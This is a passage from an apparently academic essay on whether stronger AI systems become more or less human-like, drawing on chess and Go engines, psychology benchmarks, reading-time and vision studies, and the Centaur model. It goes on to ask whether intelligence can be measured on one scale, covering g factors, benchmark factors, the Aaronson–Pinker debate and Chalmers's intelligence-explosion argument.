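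Carlson's results in Go make this explanation less likely. Adding search improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8 per cent for games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2 per cent for games from 2025, but made almost no difference for amateurs. The earlier professionals had no superhuman program to consult, so they must have found those moves by their own calculation.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

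*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess. This is evidence that a superhuman system can be somewhat human-like internally without being trained to imitate people.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that people lacked. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that another program could learn from examples and that contained information absent from human games. They then used positions that illustrated each remaining pattern as puzzles.

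In one such position, White's pieces point at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The retreat takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only way for White to keep an advantage.

Four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's move. A preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives each player's results:

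| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. The percentages represent gains of five, three, two and one puzzles, which raised the combined score from 13 out of 52 to 24. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but missed its move in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

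The grandmasters' comments suggest that they did learn something. They described some of the ideas as new or "not natural" and could explain why the ideas worked. Schut and colleagues suspect that principles players learn early, such as bringing the king to safety, limit the moves they consider, while AlphaZero is not limited in this way.

The experiment gives modest support to Deutsch's view that people can come to understand whatever a superintelligence understands. However, the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program, so AlphaZero may have others that people can't learn. Understanding a move afterwards is also much easier than finding it during a game.

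If people learn from machines, the standard of human-likeness will shift. A move that no professional would have played in 2015 may be common today, which would make an unchanged program that plays it more human-like.

### Where strength and likeness separate

As a program that starts with random moves improves, its playing strength and its agreement with human players mostly rise together. Leela's best accuracy at matching human moves rose from 26 to 46 per cent as it improved, because people and competent programs both seldom give pieces away. Many positions also have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that every system they compared matched people more often in those positions. An engine far above human level can therefore still agree with people almost half the time.

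Measures of playing strength and human-likeness diverge where people tend to make mistakes. A program that imitates players rated 1100 has to reproduce the blunders that a program playing to win has to avoid. The best players blunder less, which is why search helps to predict their moves. Beyond that level, a program can only get stronger by finding moves that even the best players would miss. None of these studies demonstrated a system that was superhuman and also predicted people as well as the best imitators did.

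Equally strong players can also differ, because many positions offer several good moves. Lin (2025) argues in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* that researchers who concentrate on rational decisions overlook style, a dimension of intelligence that reflects beliefs and preferences. Carlson gave each player a set of 32 numbers to capture personal style, which slightly improved the predictions. These numbers accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in ratings among club players and 16 per cent among stronger ones. The figures are low partly because Maia-3 already takes ratings into account, but they suggest that programs of the same strength could differ in how closely they resemble a particular person.

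Greater ability may make behaviour more similar in chess and Go than it does elsewhere. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so strong players tend towards the same moves whatever else they care about. People who plan a city or bring up a child disagree about the goal, and two able planners might become less alike as each got better at pursuing their own goal.

Many tasks outside games resemble Diplomacy more than chess because success depends on other people. A superintelligence that taught, negotiated or managed a team would have to know what people expect and often act accordingly. Unlike a chess engine, it would therefore have a reason to behave in human ways. But it could meet those expectations by predicting people accurately, as the Diplomacy program did with its separate model of human play. It wouldn't have to choose its own goals or solve problems as a person would.

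## Whether stronger models behave and compute more like people

As a chess program improves from random play, it picks the same moves as human players more often, until it starts to find better moves that they miss. Language models might also become more like people and then less like them as they improve, although most things people think about can't be won or lost like a chess game. To find out, researchers have tested models with experiments that psychologists use on people.

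### What 258 psychology experiments found

The broadest comparison is *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on a collection of 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Most of the experiments test common sense, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what somebody meant by a remark, or how objects will move. The models received the same instructions, material and response options as people, and answered each item ten times.

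The main measure is R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. Suppose people rate three causes at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100 on average, and a model rates them at 30, 50 and 70. The model's R² is 1, the maximum, because its ratings rise linearly with people's, even though they cover less of the scale. The researchers therefore also measured how far the model's full distribution of answers differed from people's, with 0 meaning no difference. As a standard for both measures, they compared random halves of the human participants with each other.

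| Material | Best model's R² | R² between people | Best model's difference in spread | Difference between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Models hardly varied their answers from one run to the next, so for the second measure the researchers asked the models to estimate how a group of people would respond. These scores measure how well a model predicts people rather than how much it behaves like them.

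Larger models came closer to people. Among models that anyone can download, the correlation between size and R² was about 0.8 for text and video and slightly lower for images. Newer models also did better, but once the researchers controlled for size, release date made a clear difference only for video. Models improved much more slowly here than on tests of mathematics, science and programming, where the best models had almost reached full marks.

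Unreliable human data can't explain the low scores. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also checked whether Gemini had seen the studies in training. It could name the source paper in 29 of 175 cases, but how well it recalled titles was not significantly related to how well it matched the human answers.

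### Whether the models differ because they are better

Models might also differ from people because they are more competent. Wu and colleagues examined this possibility using the 11 experiments whose papers report accuracy. People were right 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 73 per cent. Gemini's answers tended to match people's more closely in experiments where it did better relative to them, with a correlation of .72. The researchers say they found no evidence that superhuman models are less human-like.

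That is accurate, but these experiments were unlikely to provide such evidence. There were only 11, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from .19 to .93, and relative accuracy could account for about 4 to 86 per cent of the variation in fit. More importantly, Gemini was no more accurate than people overall, and the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks on which people perform nearly as well as possible. If people get 90 per cent of the questions right, a model that improves from 60 to 90 per cent will almost inevitably agree with them more, because the right answer is usually the common human answer.

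A proper test would need tasks that people often get wrong and models don't. Many of the other 247 experiments can't serve as this test because they measure moral or personal judgments with no agreed right answer. CogGym therefore provides good evidence that larger models match people's responses more closely on common-sense tasks, but very little evidence about what happens above human level.

### Reading, where better prediction made the fit worse

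Language models predict the next word, and the best ones now do this better than people. Reading experiments can therefore show what happens to human-likeness after a model passes human level. People read unexpected words more slowly, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a model by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it).

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits. If a model's predictions are like people's, its surprisal should be high where people slow down as they read.

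Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used reading times from two studies. In one, 181 people pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories. In the other, eye tracking recorded ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and position, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction.

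In every model family and on both datasets, the smallest model helped most in predicting reading difficulty, and each larger one helped less. The larger models underestimated the difficulty of nouns and adjectives, especially names. For example, a model that has memorised Elvis Presley's birthplace gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't expect it.

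Oh and Schuler (2023) varied model size and training data separately in a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*. They found that most models predicted human reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that further training made the predictions worse.

Earlier language models became more human-like as they got better at predicting words, but from about 2022 the relationship reversed, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to the models' memory. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Language models can also retrieve exact words from thousands of words earlier in a text.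 In "The old man the boat", most readers take "man" for a noun and have to start again, but models show only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep both readings open.

Several experiments support this explanation. Researchers have made models fit reading times better by giving them less access to earlier words, which agrees with Griffiths's view that human thinking reflects human limits. But Oh and Linzen also cite an experiment by Thamma and Heilbron (2025) in which giving models a human-like fleeting memory made the fit worse, and they call the evidence preliminary.

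*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) offers another interpretation. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers normally take its predictions from the last. Predictions from earlier layers of large models fit human reading about as well as those of small models, or better. This suggests that large models still form expectations like ours, but later layers replace them with more accurate ones.

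### Vision, where behaviour and brain activity separate

Programs that recognise objects in photographs show a similar pattern. For years, the more accurate ones were also better at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that this trend had reversed. In three experiments, newer and more accurate programs predicted this activity less well because they relied on different features of the images from those people use. The researchers removed the trade-off by also training programs to rely on the features people use.

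In a 2025 follow-up, Abdülkadir Gökce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision models trained under controlled conditions. As the models got larger, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of people and monkeys, but their match with brain activity levelled off. The match did not get worse, and the two studies used different models, so it is unclear whether accuracy itself reduces the match.

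### Whether reasoning models are too rational to simulate people

A "base" model is a language model before developers train it to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this later training with Psych-201, a collection of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They scored each model by the probability it gave to each participant's actual responses.

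Newer base models in Alibaba's Qwen family predicted people better than older ones, but further training made models worse at it. The researchers report this loss as an effect size, the difference between two sets of scores divided by their typical spread, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. It was 0.14 for training in reasoning, 0.11 for training to follow instructions and 0.07 for training to handle images. The loss from instruction training has also grown with each generation of Qwen:

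| Generation | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

After training, the models' most likely answer matched the most common human answer less often, so the models hadn't simply become less random than people. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

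*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) gives a clear case of models reasoning more correctly than people. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of nights, a sprinkler independently runs on 30 per cent, and nothing else wets the lawn. If you find the lawn wet, the chance that it rained is 59 per cent. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance falls back to 30 per cent, because the sprinkler explains the wet grass. People typically lower their estimate too little in such cases, or not at all. Most of the models lowered it much more than people did, and instructions to reason step by step often widened the difference.

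Whether stronger models answer more like people can depend on the question. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) compared answers about preferences, such as attitudes to losses, with answers about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences, but often gave rational answers about beliefs. One reason may be that a question about probability has a correct answer to learn, while a dislike of losses is partly a matter of taste.

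Other failures to simulate people have little to do with rationality. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which reproduces the range of things people might do. Five AI negotiators had fifteen turns to agree on a regulation, after which an authority would decide any open points. Without an organised record of the negotiation, they left the decision to the authority in 314 of 315 runs. In one family of models, reasoning made the negotiation look more human by producing more varied moves and more concessions, but the outcome was no more human, because all fifteen runs still ended without agreement.

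*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) likewise found that models changed their beliefs more readily than people and favoured neutral positions. Larger models generally made smaller errors, and the later stage of training had no consistent effect. "Too rational" therefore describes some differences between reasoning models and people but is a poor general explanation.

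### Centaur, a model trained to respond as people do

Developers usually train models to give good answers, but they can also train them to answer as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made their model, Centaur, by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains written records of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and planning tasks. The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest.

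On average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made. The figure was about 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the log-likelihoods in the paper.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also predicted people better than Llama did in a familiar task with a new story, in a gambling game with an extra option, and in logic problems, which Psych-101 leaves out.

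The researchers then let Centaur play without seeing any human choices as it played. In a slot-machine game, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. In a game where participants guess what others will do, Centaur, like people, was worse at predicting artificial players than human ones, with 35 per cent accuracy compared with 64 per cent.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur lacked some basic human limits. According to a *Science* report reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and would give reaction times of one millisecond if prompted to. The group's critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, concludes that the model can behave in wildly implausible ways because nothing in its design limits it the way a human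 mind is limited. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that Centaur's memory of the text it is given doesn't fade or suffer interference.

Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, so Centaur was trained on people's results on such tests. Apparently it learned to predict people's answers in the situations it was trained on without acquiring the memory limit that produces them. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as a mechanical one. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar objection, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

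Wei Liu and Nai Ding questioned whether Centaur used the meaning of its instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they inserted the instruction "Please choose option A" into its tasks, and Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct before. They concluded that it relied on statistical patterns in the data, though they tested only four tasks.

Oh and Gobet (2026) examined this criticism in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* by training fourteen smaller models on the same data. When they hid what people saw and what happened after each choice, but kept the layout and the list of past choices, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Models trained this way therefore use much more than past choices, even if they sometimes ignore instructions.

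Oh and Gobet also found that model size mattered mainly for unfamiliar tasks. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion at predicting held-out participants in experiments like those in training, but the larger models were clearly better at predicting people in 18 new experiments.

Centaur's developers did not answer Live Science's questions before its article came out. Their 2026 paper reports that Centaur's training improved its predictions on tasks it had not been trained on, with an average effect size of 0.28. This partly answers the criticism that Centaur had merely memorised patterns, but the paper doesn't discuss the 256 digits. Centaur can therefore give human-like answers in ordinary experiments and still have a superhuman memory that shows only when someone tests for it.

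### Four things that can agree

A model can match people in its answers, errors, timing or internal workings without matching them in the other three. Most of CogGym's results concern answers, and two systems can give the same answers because both are usually right. If a person and a model each get 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the questions. If the model improves to 95 per cent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77 per cent, even though its errors are still unrelated to the person's.

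To remove this effect, researchers can use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what unrelated errors would produce. Kappa is zero in both cases above. Even if the person also made every error that the improved model makes, they would agree on only 85 per cent of the questions, and kappa would be about 0.35. The model makes too few errors to match more of the person's, so a system far above human level can't match human errors closely while it is trying to be right.

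Timing is harder to compare. CogGym leaves out response times, and the reading studies time only the people, using surprisal to estimate how long each word should take. A typical language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it reads, easy or hard, so it can predict when people will hesitate without taking longer at those points. Centaur's one-millisecond reaction times were presumably numbers it wrote, not the time its computation took.

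Evidence about whether models compute like people usually comes from brain recordings. Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better after the model was trained on human choices. But in one of the tests, in which five people read short sentences, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose by only about 0.007. Such a correlation doesn't show whether the model and the brain use the information in the same way, which is also a problem for the convergence hypothesis.

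### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what a speaker knows about a language) from performance (what the speaker does with that knowledge when memory and attention are limited). Oh and Linzen discuss the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt." It is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Most people get lost on first reading because their memory limits their performance, but they have the competence to work it out with a pencil.

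Language models' surprisal doesn't reflect the trouble readers have with the last verb. Such a model may resemble people in competence while outdoing them in performance. A superintelligence could be human-like in the same way, using human concepts and rules of inference but never losing track of a long sentence or forgetting to carry a 1. An observer could still tell it from a person unless it faked such lapses.

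Machines have performance limits of their own. Models did worst on CogGym's videos, and Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poor perception and the large amount of input in a video. A model that misjudges where a ball will land may be able to predict how balls move but fail to extract the ball's position from the images. The surrounding software also affects performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, keeps its records and runs its tools. With a better harness, an agent can succeed at a task it previously failed, without any change to the model.

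### Two opposite mistakes in comparing machines with people

Anthropomorphism is the mistake of assuming that human-like behaviour has human-like causes. A model that gives the usual human answer to a moral question may not have weighed the matter as we do. Liu and Ding's test is a useful check on this assumption, because someone who understood the instruction to choose option A would have chosen it.

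Anthropocentrism is the mistake of treating the human way of doing something as the only real way. One form is excusing people's failures but not machines'. When a person stumbles over "The old man the boat", we blame a lapse of attention, but when a model fails on an oddly worded question, we may conclude that it understands nothing. Another form is dismissing a success because the method is unfamiliar. A system that recalls 256 digits fails as a model of human memory, but recalling them is still a feat of memory.

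Someone determined not to be fooled by fluent conversation may set standards that people would fail, while someone determined to be fair may explain away every error a model makes. It helps to give people and models the same instructions, practice and chances to respond, and to change the task in ways that should affect the results if the suspected process is at work. It also helps to decide in advance whether to measure level of intelligence or human-likeness, since a perfect score may be good evidence of intelligence and evidence against human-likeness.

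### What a correlation across models can show

The direction of a correlation can depend on which models researchers compare. Within each family that Oh and Schuler tested, models that were better at predicting words were worse at fitting human reading. But when they compared Meta's OPT models with OpenAI's GPT-2 models of similar size, the OPT models were generally better at both. Someone who had only the second comparison would conclude that better models are more human-like.

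Size, training data and training methods often change together, so a correlation between ability and human-likeness can't show which of them is responsible. Experiments that change one factor at a time, such as the comparison of the same models before and after reasoning training, are more informative. Models also share training text and designs, and many descend from the same earlier model, so fifty models provide less evidence than fifty independent cases would.

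A strong correlation can still be useful for prediction. If developers keep building models the same way, CogGym suggests larger ones will give more human-like answers to common-sense questions, and the reading studies suggest their expectations about words will remain unlike ours. Neither prediction can safely be extended to a superintelligence, because the reading results changed direction once models became better than people at the task, and CogGym has hardly tested models above human level.

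A correlation across existing models can't settle whether a system could be both highly capable and human-like. Developers mostly aim at ability, so any loss of human-likeness may be a side effect of what they chose to reward. Linsley and colleagues trained image models to rely on the visual features humans use, and avoided the usual trade-off between accuracy and human-likeness. Most training after the base stage makes language models worse at predicting people's behavior, but Centaur's training made one better at it.

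## Whether level of intelligence can be measured without a human standard

Researchers can tell whether level of intelligence and human-likeness vary separately only if their measure of intelligence doesn't count human-likeness. Suppose an examiner takes off marks whenever a machine solves a problem in a way no person would. The most human-like machines will then tend to score highest, but only because of the marking. Intelligence tests raise a similar worry because psychologists designed them for humans.

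### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, accounts for this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Different sets of tests also give nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and g predicts success at school and at work.

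A factor of this kind is roughly a weighted average of the test scores, with weights that capture as much of the variation as possible. If there are K tests and each pair has the same correlation r, the first factor's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 therefore give a share of 55 per cent, which is within the usual human range.

A large first factor doesn't prove that people have one general ability. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small skills, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each test adds up a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their correlation will be about 25/50, or 0.5. Ten such tests would produce the 55 per cent in the example above, even though nobody has a general ability. Tests might also correlate because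 abilities help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more history. On either account, g summarises people's abilities but doesn't cause them.

The correlations between abilities that g summarizes in people need not hold in machines. A person who can repeat a long string of digits is likely to have a larger vocabulary than average, but a few lines of code can repeat a million digits and have no vocabulary. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published by the computer scientist Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends g as a measure of differences among people but calls it "completely irrelevant to AI". He compares it to the overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also be better fencers on average, but the total doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody could use it to design a superathlete. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise warn that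 a language model's high IQ score is not evidence of the broader abilities that such a score may indicate in a person.

### How much one factor explains in AI test scores

Machines could still have a general factor of their own. To look for one, researchers treat AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, as the tests. Krakauer did this, as did the research group Epoch AI in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used larger samples. Zhu counted the same model at different reasoning settings separately.

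| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Varied, all from 2023 or later | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different benchmarks and methods. In all four, though, a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. This holds even across different categories of benchmark. Epoch AI reports a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

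Benchmark scores correlate partly because models keep improving. Among children aged 6 to 16, spelling ability, sprinting speed and shoe size correlate because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer models do better than older ones on almost everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this fall is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no fall at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of scores seemed to mainly reflect model size.

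The factor may still be real, since larger and newer models may be more able, but these findings leave open what it consists of. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

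After the first factor, Epoch AI found a second, borderline one, which is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. It was high for models that were good at using computers to carry out tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the benefit apparently didn't extend to everything else.

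Zhu tested whether such remainders matter by predicting models' results on four benchmarks of professional work, one at a time, from their results on the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation and three factors accounted for 81 per cent, though with some prediction methods the three factors did no better. A single number therefore captures most, but probably not quite all, of the differences among current models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also reports a creativity factor across 83 models that persists after controlling for reasoning ability.

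Krakauer found that the first factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent after developers began to specialise in reasoning. This would suggest that AI abilities are becoming less correlated, but the second figure comes from just four models.

The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three factors and another found only one. It suggests that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

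None of these factors puts people and machines on a common scale. Many people solve visual puzzles that models fail, but score barely above chance on graduate-level science questions that the same models answer well. This could not happen if one index determined all results, because anyone who beat a model on one benchmark would have a higher index and so beat it on every other. An index can therefore rank models quite accurately without showing where a person would rank among them.

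### Why there may be no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem has no solution. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are enormously many goals and environments. Producing one score requires dividing these into types, weighting each type, and combining the results. They argue that for any such scheme, another that is about as plausible will give a very different answer.

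Suppose a machine scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for handling unfamiliar objects, while a person scores 5 and 6. If mathematics has weight w and handling objects has weight 1 − w, the machine's total is 3 + 6w and the person's is 6 − w. The machine has the higher total if w is more than 3/7, and the person does if w is less. Nothing about the machine or the person determines the right weight.

When people measure intelligence, they tend to weight abilities in ways that favour themselves. We count solving verbal puzzles as a sign of intelligence more readily than seeing or grasping, though engineers have found seeing and grasping very hard to reproduce. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people also fail in most environments, such as the deep sea or interstellar space. Judging a chess program by its inability to find its way to city hall is as unfair as a dolphin judging us by our skill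 at echolocation.

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay from The Technium on the writer Kevin Kelly's website, draws the stronger conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't place squirrels above or below humans in intelligence.

### A machine that is better at everything

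The squirrel is hard to rank because it is better than us at some things and worse at others. The problem disappears for a machine that is better at everything. Let a₁, a₂, … be the machine's scores on a list of tasks, b₁, b₂, … the person's scores, and w₁, w₂, … any positive weights. The difference between their totals is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

If a machine scores higher than humans on every task, its total score is higher however the tasks are weighted. "Smarter than humans" then has a clear meaning even without a single scale of intelligence. I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in this way, as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities.

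Bostrom's definition allows a few exceptions, but these make little difference to an overall score unless they are weighted heavily. Suppose a machine is 10 points ahead of a person on 99 tasks and 20 points behind on one. The person's total is higher only if that one task has more than a third of all the weight. Anyone who chose such a weighting would have to explain why one task, such as judging jokes, matters more than half as much as the other 99 combined.

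This reply works only for a limited list of tasks. For any machine, someone could invent a task that rewards what a particular person would do and the machine wouldn't, so no machine can be better at every conceivable task. People therefore have to choose the list, and their interests will influence the choice. But they can choose tasks without requiring a human way of doing them. People chose chess as a test of intelligence, for example, and Deep Blue passed it without playing like a person.

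The comparison also gives an order but not the size of the gap. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI ability has meaningful intervals. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100, and Epoch AI's index has the same weakness. This is a problem for Chalmers's definition of superintelligence, which depends on the size of such gaps. A large gap is easier to recognise on a particular task, such as when a machine does in an afternoon what takes the best specialists ten years.

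It is still unclear whether such a machine could exist. The Technium essay argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. It notes that machines as a class can outdo people physically, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines have different designs.

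Trade-offs limit what a designer can achieve with fixed resources, but a superintelligence needs to beat people, not the best possible specialist machine at each task. It may have far more memory and computing power than a brain, and it could include specialised programs and pass each task to the right one. The trade-off argument gives no reason to think such a system would be below human level at anything important.

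### Aaronson and Pinker on whether "superintelligence" makes sense

Pinker and Aaronson had been arguing about this since June 2022, when Aaronson published an essay by Pinker with his own reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a player who wants to win is stupid for one who wants to lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that AI will bring "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

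Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but he offered an example. It began with a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original and knows the physics of 1904. The simulation would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added fast copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, who could all work together. He thought we should call these minds superintelligent if they left the original humans with little to do except try to understand their results.

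Pinker replied that Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas. Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and believed that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A simulation that offered such opinions in seconds would not obviously be superintelligent. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in searching an exponentially large space of possible theories, and that experiments would still take as long as they do now.

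The point about experiments is sound. The point about searching is weaker because, as Aaronson answered, the simulation has Einstein's talent for finding short cuts as well as greater speed. Einstein's uneven abilities are a good reason to think speed alone would not make him a superintelligence, since he would not exceed the best humans in virtually all domains. This unevenness matters less for the whole group, which has experts in more fields.

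In the second exchange, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define those powers and would recognise them on sight, but no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and cold breath, and we will almost certainly never meet anyone who has them all. Aaronson replied that this changes the subject. He calls a concept coherent if we could recognise an example of it. By that standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible to build, while a square circle is incoherent. If Pinker would recognise a superintelligence, they disagree only about whether anyone can build one.

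Pinker answered that by "incoherent" he had meant that the term he was criticising doesn't refer to any single phenomenon. Aaronson imagined a 19th-century sceptic saying the same of a device that plays music, sends messages, keeps a calendar and does difficult calculations. These tasks seem to have nothing in common, yet a general-purpose computer does them all. Language models that can write programs, translate and prove theorems have since made Pinker's picture of intelligence as a set of separate gadgets less convincing, though in Epoch AI's contingent world developers would still have to work on each skill.

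Aaronson's example counts as a superintelligence because of what it discovers and how soon, so his standard doesn't depend on human-likeness. He gave the example a human-like mind because that was the easiest way to show that a superintelligence is possible, and he expects real AI to depart from the human design wherever this is convenient.

### An intelligence explosion without general intelligence

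Chalmers also gives a second version of his argument for superintelligence that uses specific capacities, such as programming, instead of a general measure of intelligence.

Let G(x) be the programming ability of system x, and let G′(x) be the greatest programming ability of any system that x could create. Chalmers assumes that we can create a system with more of this ability than we have. He also assumes that better programmers can create proportionately better programmers, so that whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

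G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If the first machine is 10 per cent better at programming than we are, it can create one at least 10 per cent better than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, this ability will have grown more than a hundredfold, unless something prevents the machines from using their abilities.

Growth in G matters to most people only if other abilities grow too. Let H be one of these, such as scientific reasoning. Chalmers needs G and H to be linked, so that for any level of H, a high enough G guarantees more than that level. The link only has to hold in some type of system that we can build, and it can be indirect. For instance, better programmers aren't necessarily happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

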